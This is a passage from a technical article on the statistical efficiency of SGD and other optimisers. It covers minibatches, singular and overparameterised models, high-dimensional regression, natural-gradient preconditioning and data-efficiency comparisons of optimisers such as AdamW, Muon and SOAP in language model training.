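- The variance exceeds its limit by a fraction of about 5.6/(c·k^(1/4)), so intervals are too narrow.
- The average is off-centre by about 0.24c/k^(1/4) standard deviations.

After a hundred million tosses with c = 1, the variance is 5.6 per cent too large and the shift is 0.0024 standard deviations. With c = 10, the variance is 0.6 per cent too large and the shift is 0.024 standard deviations. Longer steps therefore reduce the excess variance but increase the shift.

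An excess variance of 5 per cent barely affects the coverage of a confidence interval. For one parameter with cH = 1, the excess falls to that level after about 10,000 observations. With cH = 0.1 it takes 100 million, so intervals are least reliable in flat directions. A small shift in the estimate has little effect on the coverage of a two-sided interval, because the extra misses on one side are mostly offset by fewer on the other, but it directly affects the coverage of a one-sided interval.

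*Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that, for certain step sizes, a Gaussian approximation is more accurate with the covariance for the actual length of the run than with the limiting sandwich covariance. The lower-bound paper shows that the bias term, k^(1/2−a), remains after this correction. Step exponents closer to 1 should then become more attractive, because they shrink the bias while the correction accounts for the excess variance.

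The covariance is also unknown in practice. A multiplier bootstrap needs no formula for it. The method runs extra copies of SGD on the same data stream, each with its own random weights on the gradients, and uses the spread of their estimates to form the confidence interval. Each copy requires one extra gradient per observation.

### When time runs out before data

Fisher efficiency measures accuracy per observation. If observations are plentiful and computing time is short, accuracy per second matters more, and a method that needs little computation per observation may do better by processing more data.

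In 2004, Bottou and Le Cun compared two methods that are equally accurate per observation. A batch Newton method has to pass over all N observations several times to come within the statistical error, and the number of passes grows as log log N. A one-pass method with the right preconditioner takes constant time per observation, so it can process about N log log N observations in the same time. Log log N grows so slowly that the constant factors matter more in practice.

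One experiment used a single sigmoid unit with 20 inputs and averaged the results over a hundred random orderings of a million training examples. The batch and one-pass methods had almost the same test error for the same number of examples. For the same computing time, the one-pass method was always more accurate.

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet extended the argument in 2008 to methods that are not equally accurate per observation. They divided a trained model's error into three parts, which come from the limits of the model, the finite sample, and stopping the optimisation early. With little data, the sample limits accuracy, so it makes sense to optimise precisely. When there is more data than time to process it, optimising precisely on one sample wastes time that could go into new observations.

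A method that needs more data can still be faster if each update takes less computation. An update takes about d operations for plain SGD and d² for a method with a full preconditioner. If SGD needs r times as much data for the same excess loss, it is faster whenever r is below d. With r = 15 and a thousand parameters, SGD is about 67 times faster. In Martens' example with curvatures 1, 2, …, d, r is about d/4 when c = 1, so SGD is about four times faster for any large d. With r = 15 and only two parameters, the preconditioned method is much faster.

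Averaging brings r down to 1 in long runs with little extra computation, so there is less reason to accept an inefficient method. A full preconditioner is then worth its extra computation only if it reduces the starting-point term enough. Discarding early iterates also reduces that term, so the preconditioner helps most when the run is short compared with 1/(αλ_min).

### What minibatches change

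Many programs average the gradients of m observations before each update. This leaves the noise part of the excess loss unchanged. The starting-point term depends on the number of updates, which falls from k to k/m, so this term grows by a factor of m² if the step size stays the same. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, batches of 100 move the crossover from two million observations to 20 billion for plain averaged SGD, and from 200 to two million with B = H.

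Larger batches waste less data if they allow longer steps. In linear regression with d independent standard Gaussian inputs and batches of m observations, the mean squared error stays bounded only if the step size is below 2m/(m + d + 1). With a hundred inputs, this limit is about 0.02 for single observations, 0.18 for batches of ten and 1 for batches of a hundred. Up to a batch size of roughly d/10, the limit rises almost in proportion to m, so longer steps nearly make up for having fewer updates. Beyond a few times d, the limit levels off towards 2, and larger batches mainly reduce the number of updates available to remove the starting error.

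Large batches are still useful when many processors can compute gradients at once, because training time then depends mostly on the number of updates. With batches large enough to make the noise negligible, plain gradient descent with a step of 1/200 takes about 1,080 updates to reduce the excess loss in the example from 50 to 0.001. With B = H and a step of 1/2, it takes eight updates. The transformer experiments with the full Gauss–Newton matrix followed the same pattern.

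## Overparameterised models and neural networks

The efficiency results so far assume that F is invertible, that the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow, that the method uses each observation once, and that it converges to a single θ*. Neural networks can violate all of these assumptions. Many are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than the data can determine. Part of the theory still holds if one bounds the error in the predictions instead of the error in the parameters.

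### Parameters that the data cannot identify

A very small example is the model

y = abx + ε,

with parameters a and b, a standard Gaussian input x, and Gaussian noise ε of variance 1. The data depend on a and b only through their product, so no amount of data can distinguish a = 1, b = 6 from a = 2, b = 3. The score is εx times the vector u = (b, a), and the Fisher information is

F = uuᵀ.

This matrix has rank one, or rank zero if a and b are both 0, so F⁻¹ does not exist. F maps the direction (a, −b) to zero, because a small move that way leaves the product ab unchanged to first order.

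In terms of the product w = ab, the model is an ordinary regression with one parameter and Fisher information 1, so the bound on the variance of an estimate of w is 1/k. With two parameters, the bound for a smooth function with gradient z is zᵀF†z/k, where F† inverts F on the directions that F does not map to zero, provided z has no component in the directions that F does map to zero. The gradient of ab is u, and uᵀF†u = 1, so the bound is again 1/k. The excess loss at the bound is therefore 1/(2k), although the model has two parameters. More generally, if a correct model's F has the same rank r at all parameters near the true ones, the excess loss at the bound is r/(2k) instead of d/(2k).

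Averaged SGD reaches this bound while updating a and b. If g is the gradient with respect to w, a step of size η changes the product by about −η(a² + b²)g. This is SGD on w with preconditioner a² + b², and averaging removes the preconditioner's effect on the limiting variance. The average of the products has variance 1/k to leading order if the step exponent is between 1/2 and 1 and a and b do not both tend to zero. Each update multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g², which is very close to 1, so the limits of a and b depend on the starting point.

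### The learning coefficient

If the true product is zero, the rank of F is no longer constant near the true parameters. It is one along each axis and zero where the axes cross. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory for such singular models. It concerns Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's predictions over the posterior distribution of the parameters. As *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) sets out, the expected excess loss is

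λ/k − (m − 1)/(k log k),

up to smaller terms. Here λ is the learning coefficient and m, its multiplicity, is a positive integer.

The numbers λ and m measure how much prior probability lies close to the truth. The prior probability of the parameters with excess loss below a small δ is proportional to δ^λ (log 1/δ)^(m−1).

- In a regular model, the excess loss is quadratic near θ*, so these parameters fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √δ. Its volume is proportional to δ^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.
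- In the model abx with true product zero, the excess loss is a²b²/2, so these parameters satisfy |ab| < √(2δ). They form a cross along the two axes, whose area is proportional to √δ · log(1/δ) for small δ. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Suppose a Bayesian predicts the observations one after another. The total excess loss after k predictions is about minus the logarithm of the prior probability of parameters whose loss is within 1/k of the lowest. This is λ log k − (m − 1) log log k, and the formula above is the increase in this total from one observation to the next.

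The learning coefficient here is 1/2, compared with d/2 = 1 for a regular model with two parameters. It is also 1/2 when the true product is nonzero, but then m = 1, so the saving from the singular point itself is only the term 1/(k log k).

The saving can be large with more inputs. Replacing bx with b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀₀x₁₀₀ gives a model with 101 parameters. F has rank 100 and λ = 50 when the true function is not zero, but λ is still 1/2 when it is zero, so the excess loss is a hundred times smaller in that case.

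This gain is a form of superefficiency. The model contains every linear function of the hundred inputs, so the local minimax theorem sets a lower limit of 50/k on the worst-case excess loss near any of them, including zero. A smooth prior on a and b places a lot of probability on functions close to zero, which reduces the error if the true function is exactly zero. But for some function within a distance of order 1/√k from zero, the error must be about 50/k or more. Maximum likelihood gains nothing at zero, because here it is the same as least squares, which has an excess loss of about 50/k whichever linear function is true.

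*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that most machine learning models, deep networks in particular, are singular. The exact learning coefficient is known for only a few models. It is the smallest of the local coefficients at the parameters that produce the true distribution, so any of these local coefficients is an upper bound. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula for the local coefficient at many of the points where the set of these parameters is smooth, and uses it to bound the learning coefficient of a mixture of binomial distributions.

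### Slow learning near singular points

In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) study networks with tanh hidden units and mixtures of Gaussians. At singular points, the maximum likelihood estimator is not Gaussian even in the large-sample limit, and standard criteria for choosing model size fail. The classical theory still holds if the true parameters are far enough from any singular point.

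The closer the two components of a mixture are, the more data it takes to estimate the distance between them accurately. Consider an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, a known overall mean, and an unknown distance u between their centres. For small u, the density depends on u almost entirely through u², and the Fisher information about u is approximately u²/8 per observation. Estimating a distance of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 therefore takes about eight million observations. If u is zero, the error of its estimate after k observations is of order k^(−1/4) instead of the usual 1/√k.

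Singular points also slow training when the true parameters are elsewhere. Suppose the true product in the model abx is 1, and SGD starts at a = b = 0.001 with a step of 0.01. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both are tiny at first. Ignoring noise, the product takes about 690 observations to reach one half. Starting both parameters at 0.000001 doubles this delay. In larger networks, such delays appear as plateaus, long periods in which the loss hardly falls.

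The natural gradient removes the delay in this example. With F† in place of F⁻¹, the product moves towards 1 at the same rate wherever a and b start, and would reach one half after about 69 observations if the steps were infinitesimal. With a step size of 0.01, however, the first update moves a and b from 0.001 to about 5, so the product overshoots 1 and reaches about 25. Near a singular point, the method therefore needs a very small step size or a small multiple of the identity added to F.

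Amari (2018) later confirmed that the natural gradient avoids this slowdown, and gave a reason why plain gradient descent may not suffer much from it in large networks. In small networks, parts of a singular region can attract the parameters, but interactions between many hidden units remove these parts.

### When the number of parameters grows with the data

Even without singularities, the limit F⁻¹/k is accurate only if k is much larger than d. Take linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ². The classical formula for the excess squared prediction error, which is twice the excess loss for (y − xᵀθ)²/2, is σ²d/k. If d is below k − 1, the exact value for least squares is

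σ²d/(k − d − 1).

The difference arises because the error depends on the inverse of the inputs' sample covariance matrix, and the average of that inverse is larger than the inverse of the average matrix. In large models, the exact error is 1.11 times the value given by the classical formula at k = 10d, 2 times at k = 2d, and 11 times at k = 1.1d.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that when the linear model is correct, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error over all θ* than least squares. Switching to another estimator therefore cannot avoid the increase in the worst case. For any distribution of the inputs, the worst-case error is at least σ²d/(k − d + 1), so Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest possible. The worst-case error can also be infinite. For example, an input that is zero in 99 per cent of observations may be zero throughout a sample.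 Its coefficient is then unknown and could be arbitrarily large.

Apart from the effect of its starting matrix, recursive least squares matches this error in one pass. Plain SGD does worse, even when every direction has the same curvature. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, and let q be the excess squared prediction error. With a step of c/d, one observation changes the average of q by

(1/d) · [−2cq + c²(q + σ²)],

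up to terms of order 1/d². As d grows with k/d fixed, the random fluctuations average out and q follows a deterministic curve. The best c at each moment is q/(q + σ²). If q starts at q₀, the error with this ideal schedule satisfies

log(q₀/q) + σ²(1/q − 1/q₀) = k/d.

The table shows the errors, in units of σ², for a start with q₀ = 100σ².

| Observations per parameter | Classical formula, d/k | Least squares | Last iterate of SGD, ideal steps |
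|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0110 |

SGD is Fisher efficient in this example because its ideal step size tends to 1/k and its error tends to σ²d/k. But with ten observations per parameter, its error is still more than twice that of least squares.

The limits are more complicated when curvature differs between directions. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) describes a result by Paquette and colleagues for an idealised version of Muon on high-dimensional least squares. This version learns faster than SGD in directions with enough curvature to stand out from the noise at a given batch size, and the speedup depends on the square root of the curvature. In the other directions, it behaves like SGD.

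### Why maximum likelihood stops being the best choice

*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) explains that when k/d is fixed, the total Fisher information per parameter stays finite, so the error of each parameter does not vanish. The errors in all the other parameters then act as extra noise in the estimate of any single parameter. Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, use this idea to derive a lower bound for estimators that minimise a convex loss of the residuals in linear regression.

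1. After a correction for having used the same observation in the fit, each residual behaves like the original noise plus independent Gaussian noise. With standard Gaussian inputs, the variance of the extra noise is the excess squared prediction error q.
2. Let I be the Fisher information of the original noise about a shift in its centre, which is 1/σ² for Gaussian noise. The combined noise has information of at most I/(1 + qI).
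3. Fitting d parameters to k such observations gives an error of at least d/k divided by this information, so q ≥ (d/k)(1 + qI)/I.
4. Solving for q gives q ≥ d/((k − d)I).

The error is at least k/(k − d) times the classical bound, d/(kI). For Gaussian noise, least squares attains the new bound in the limit.

For other noise distributions, maximum likelihood may no longer be the best estimator of this kind, because its loss suits the original noise but not the combined noise. *High-dimensional regression* (Bean, 2013) presents results for double-exponential noise, obtained with Noureddine El Karoui, Peter Bickel and others. For this noise, maximum likelihood minimises absolute error, which is twice as efficient as minimising squared error when d is fixed. In simulations with a thousand observations, minimising squared error did better once d/k exceeded about 0.3.

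Bean and colleagues also derived the best convex loss for noise whose log-density is concave. This loss depends on the noise density after smoothing with a Gaussian of variance q, so it changes with d/k. For double-exponential noise of variance 2 and k = 2d, using it reduces q from 2 for least squares to about 1.8. Donoho and Montanari's lower bound is 1 in this case, so even the best convex loss does not reach it. On a stream, d/k falls as observations arrive, so the best loss would gradually approach the log-likelihood.

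Advani and Ganguli, in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, find a similar result when the parameters have a known prior distribution. If the prior and the noise both have concave log-densities, minimising a suitable loss and penalty attains the lowest possible mean squared error. This loss and penalty differ from those that give the most probable parameters under the posterior, which are not the best estimate in high dimensions.

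Confidence intervals also need new methods. According to *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016), when d/k does not tend to zero, bootstrap inference fails and residuals no longer give accurate information about the noise distribution.

Donoho and Montanari prove their results with approximate message passing, a first-order algorithm. It resembles gradient descent on the whole data set, with an extra term that depends on the previous iteration's residuals. They give its exact error after any fixed number of iterations. When d is fixed, a single Newton-like step from a good starting estimate is enough for efficiency, but in high dimensions the algorithm has to pass over the stored data many times.

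### Repeated passes over the same data

When SGD makes several passes over k stored observations, its error consists of the distance from its output to the empirical risk minimiser θ̂ and the distance from θ̂ to θ*. More passes reduce only the first distance, so the bound depends on the number of distinct observations, not the number of gradients.

When SGD estimates the mean of k Gaussian observations with step size 1/j at update j, it returns the sample mean after one pass and the same sample mean after two, so the variance stays at σ²/k. Counting each gradient as a new observation would give a bound of σ²/(2k), half the actual variance.

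Extra passes can still help a method that has not yet come close to θ̂. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100 and a starting distance of 10 in the flat direction, averaged SGD with a step of 1/200 had an excess loss of about 200 times the bound after 10,000 observations. If it keeps drawing at random from those observations, the excess loss falls to about 3.1 times the bound after the equivalent of ten passes and 1.03 times after a hundred. Further passes cannot bring it below the excess loss of θ̂, which is close to the bound.

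A model that can fit every training example exactly has many empirical risk minimisers. More passes over the data reduce the training loss towards its minimum, but the error on new data depends on which minimiser the method approaches.

### Several minima

The losses of neural networks have many minima, partly because of symmetry. In a network with one layer of tanh units, swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all weights into and out of one unit. With ten hidden units, these changes turn one typical minimum into about 3.7 billion equivalent ones. These minima all give the same predictions, but averaging the parameters of two runs that reach different ones can give a useless network. Averaging the runs' predictions avoids this problem.

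The central limit theorems still apply locally. If averaged SGD converges to a minimum θ_m with an invertible Hessian, and the usual smoothness conditions hold nearby, its error around θ_m has the sandwich covariance evaluated at θ_m. Near that minimum, no regular estimator of θ_m is more accurate to leading order. These results don't establish how likely a run is to reach θ_m or how good θ_m is.

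When minima differ in expected loss, the choice of minimum eventually matters more than efficiency. Suppose a model has d = 1,000 parameters, and the expected loss at one minimum is 0.01 nats above the lowest. The sampling error, d/(2k), falls to 0.01 nats after k = 50,000 observations. With more observations, it is smaller than the gap between the minima.

In overparameterised networks, minima often form continuous valleys instead of isolated points. The model abx, with parameters a and b, has such a valley because its predictions depend only on the product ab. Where minima form a valley, a local efficiency result has to be about predictions rather than individual parameters. SGD may also keep moving along the valley. In the abx model, a constant step of 0.01 shrinks the difference between a² and b² by a factor of e in about 10,000 observations, even after ab has settled. This movement does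 not change the model's predictions, but in other networks, parameters in the same valley of the training loss may predict very differently on new data.

### Preconditioning with more parameters than data

In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) calculate how the choice of minimiser affects predictions in linear regression with more parameters (d) than training examples (k). Many parameter vectors θ then fit the training data exactly. Starting from zero, gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner C converges to the one with the smallest θᵀC⁻¹θ. Plain gradient descent finds the shortest vector, while natural gradient descent finds the one whose predictions have the smallest mean square over the input distribution.

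The error formula has two parts. The variance comes from fitting the noise in the training outputs, and the bias is the error that remains without noise. Among a wide class of preconditioners, F⁻¹ gives the lowest variance, σ²k/(d − k). The preconditioner with the lowest bias depends on θ*, which is unknown.

The table applies their formulas to d = 2k, with input variance 1 in half the directions and 100 in the other half. It shows the bias as a share of the noise-free output's variance. In the "even" case, θ* has components of similar size in all directions. In the "misaligned" case, θ* is larger in the directions of low input variance, so that every direction contributes equally to the output.

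| Preconditioner | Bias, even θ* | Bias, misaligned θ* | Variance due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (gradient descent) | 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.05σ² |
| F^(−1/2) | 0.17 | 0.87 | 1.74σ² |
| F⁻¹ (natural gradient) | 0.50 | 0.50 | σ² |

For an even θ*, gradient descent is better than natural gradient descent when the noise variance is below about 10 per cent of the variance of the noise-free output, and worse above that. At the crossover, preconditioning with F^(−1/2) gives a total error over 40 per cent lower than either method. For a misaligned θ*, natural gradient descent is better at every noise level, and gradient descent is worse than predicting zero when there is no noise.

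Amari and colleagues show that if a model is misspecified because it omits inputs that affect the output, those inputs act like additional noise, which favours the natural gradient. Stopping early can favour gradient descent, because the variance rises throughout training.

These advantages require the Fisher information F under the true input distribution. If a program estimates F from the training inputs alone, each update is still a combination of those inputs, and the method converges to the same solution as plain gradient descent. It may converge faster, but its final predictions are no better. Additional unlabelled inputs are enough to improve the estimate of F.

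Amari and colleagues tested the predictions on small networks trained to imitate other networks on the image data sets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated F from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. As they added noise to the training outputs, the test error of gradient descent rose faster than that of natural gradient descent. With fewer unlabelled images, natural gradient descent behaved more like gradient descent. These trends agree with the linear theory, although nobody has proved that it applies to such networks.

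### Data efficiency in language models

Recent studies of language models measure how much text one optimiser needs to match another. Everett and Qiu trained models with 51 to 253 million parameters using AdamW, Muon, SOAP and ADANA, a variant of Adam whose momentum memory grows during training. They varied training length from 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for the best use of computing power, to 256 times that for the smallest model.

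Muon and SOAP needed less text than AdamW by a roughly constant factor over most of this range. ADANA started behind both but gained on them in longer runs, eventually overtaking Muon and becoming competitive with SOAP. Everett and Qiu cite earlier measurements by Wen and colleagues, in which AdamW needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as much text as Muon or SOAP in models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion.

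*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a result in which Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW on models with several billion parameters. Such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. For example, Everett and Qiu found that the best averaging window for AdamW's squared gradients grew from 20 updates in the shortest runs to 1,280 in runs 128 times as long. In An and Huo's efficiency theorem for Adam, this window also grows with the length of the run.

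None of these studies tests Fisher efficiency, because they compare optimisers with each other rather than with an information bound. If two methods were both efficient and near the same minimum, the ratio of the data they need would tend to 1 as training continued. A constant ratio above 1 means that at least one method is inefficient or that the runs have not reached the regime where the bound applies.

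A rough calculation supports the second explanation. If tokens were independent, the model correct and every parameter identifiable, the excess loss at 20 tokens per parameter would be d/(2k) = 0.025 nats. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), AdamW's validation loss was 0.065 higher than SOAP's for a model with 124 million parameters and 0.056 higher for one with 760 million. Under the same assumptions, an efficient method's entire excess loss would be this large at eight or nine tokens per parameter. Sampling error around a shared minimum is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps. But dependence between tokens and errors in the model could make the true limit much larger than d/(2k).

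Widely differing curvatures could delay the limit far beyond any practical run. Suppose a model has a million directions and the i-th has curvature 1/i². With a step size of about 1, SGD needs about i² observations to learn the i-th direction, so after 20 million observations it has learned only about 4,500 of them. Most of the excess loss is then in directions SGD has barely begun to learn, and it can fall more slowly than 1/k for most of the run.

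Changing more than the optimiser can save much more data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and combines repeated passes, stronger regularisation, larger models and ensembles of separately trained models. Extrapolating to unlimited model and ensemble size, it estimates that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data as this combination to reach the same loss. The baseline's relative efficiency would then be about 19 per cent, although Fisher's measure compares estimators within one fixed model and much of this gain comes from changing the model.

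A direct test would need data from a known source, such as a fixed network that generates the training outputs. One could then train a second network of the same form on increasing amounts of data and compare 2k times its excess loss with the rank of F.
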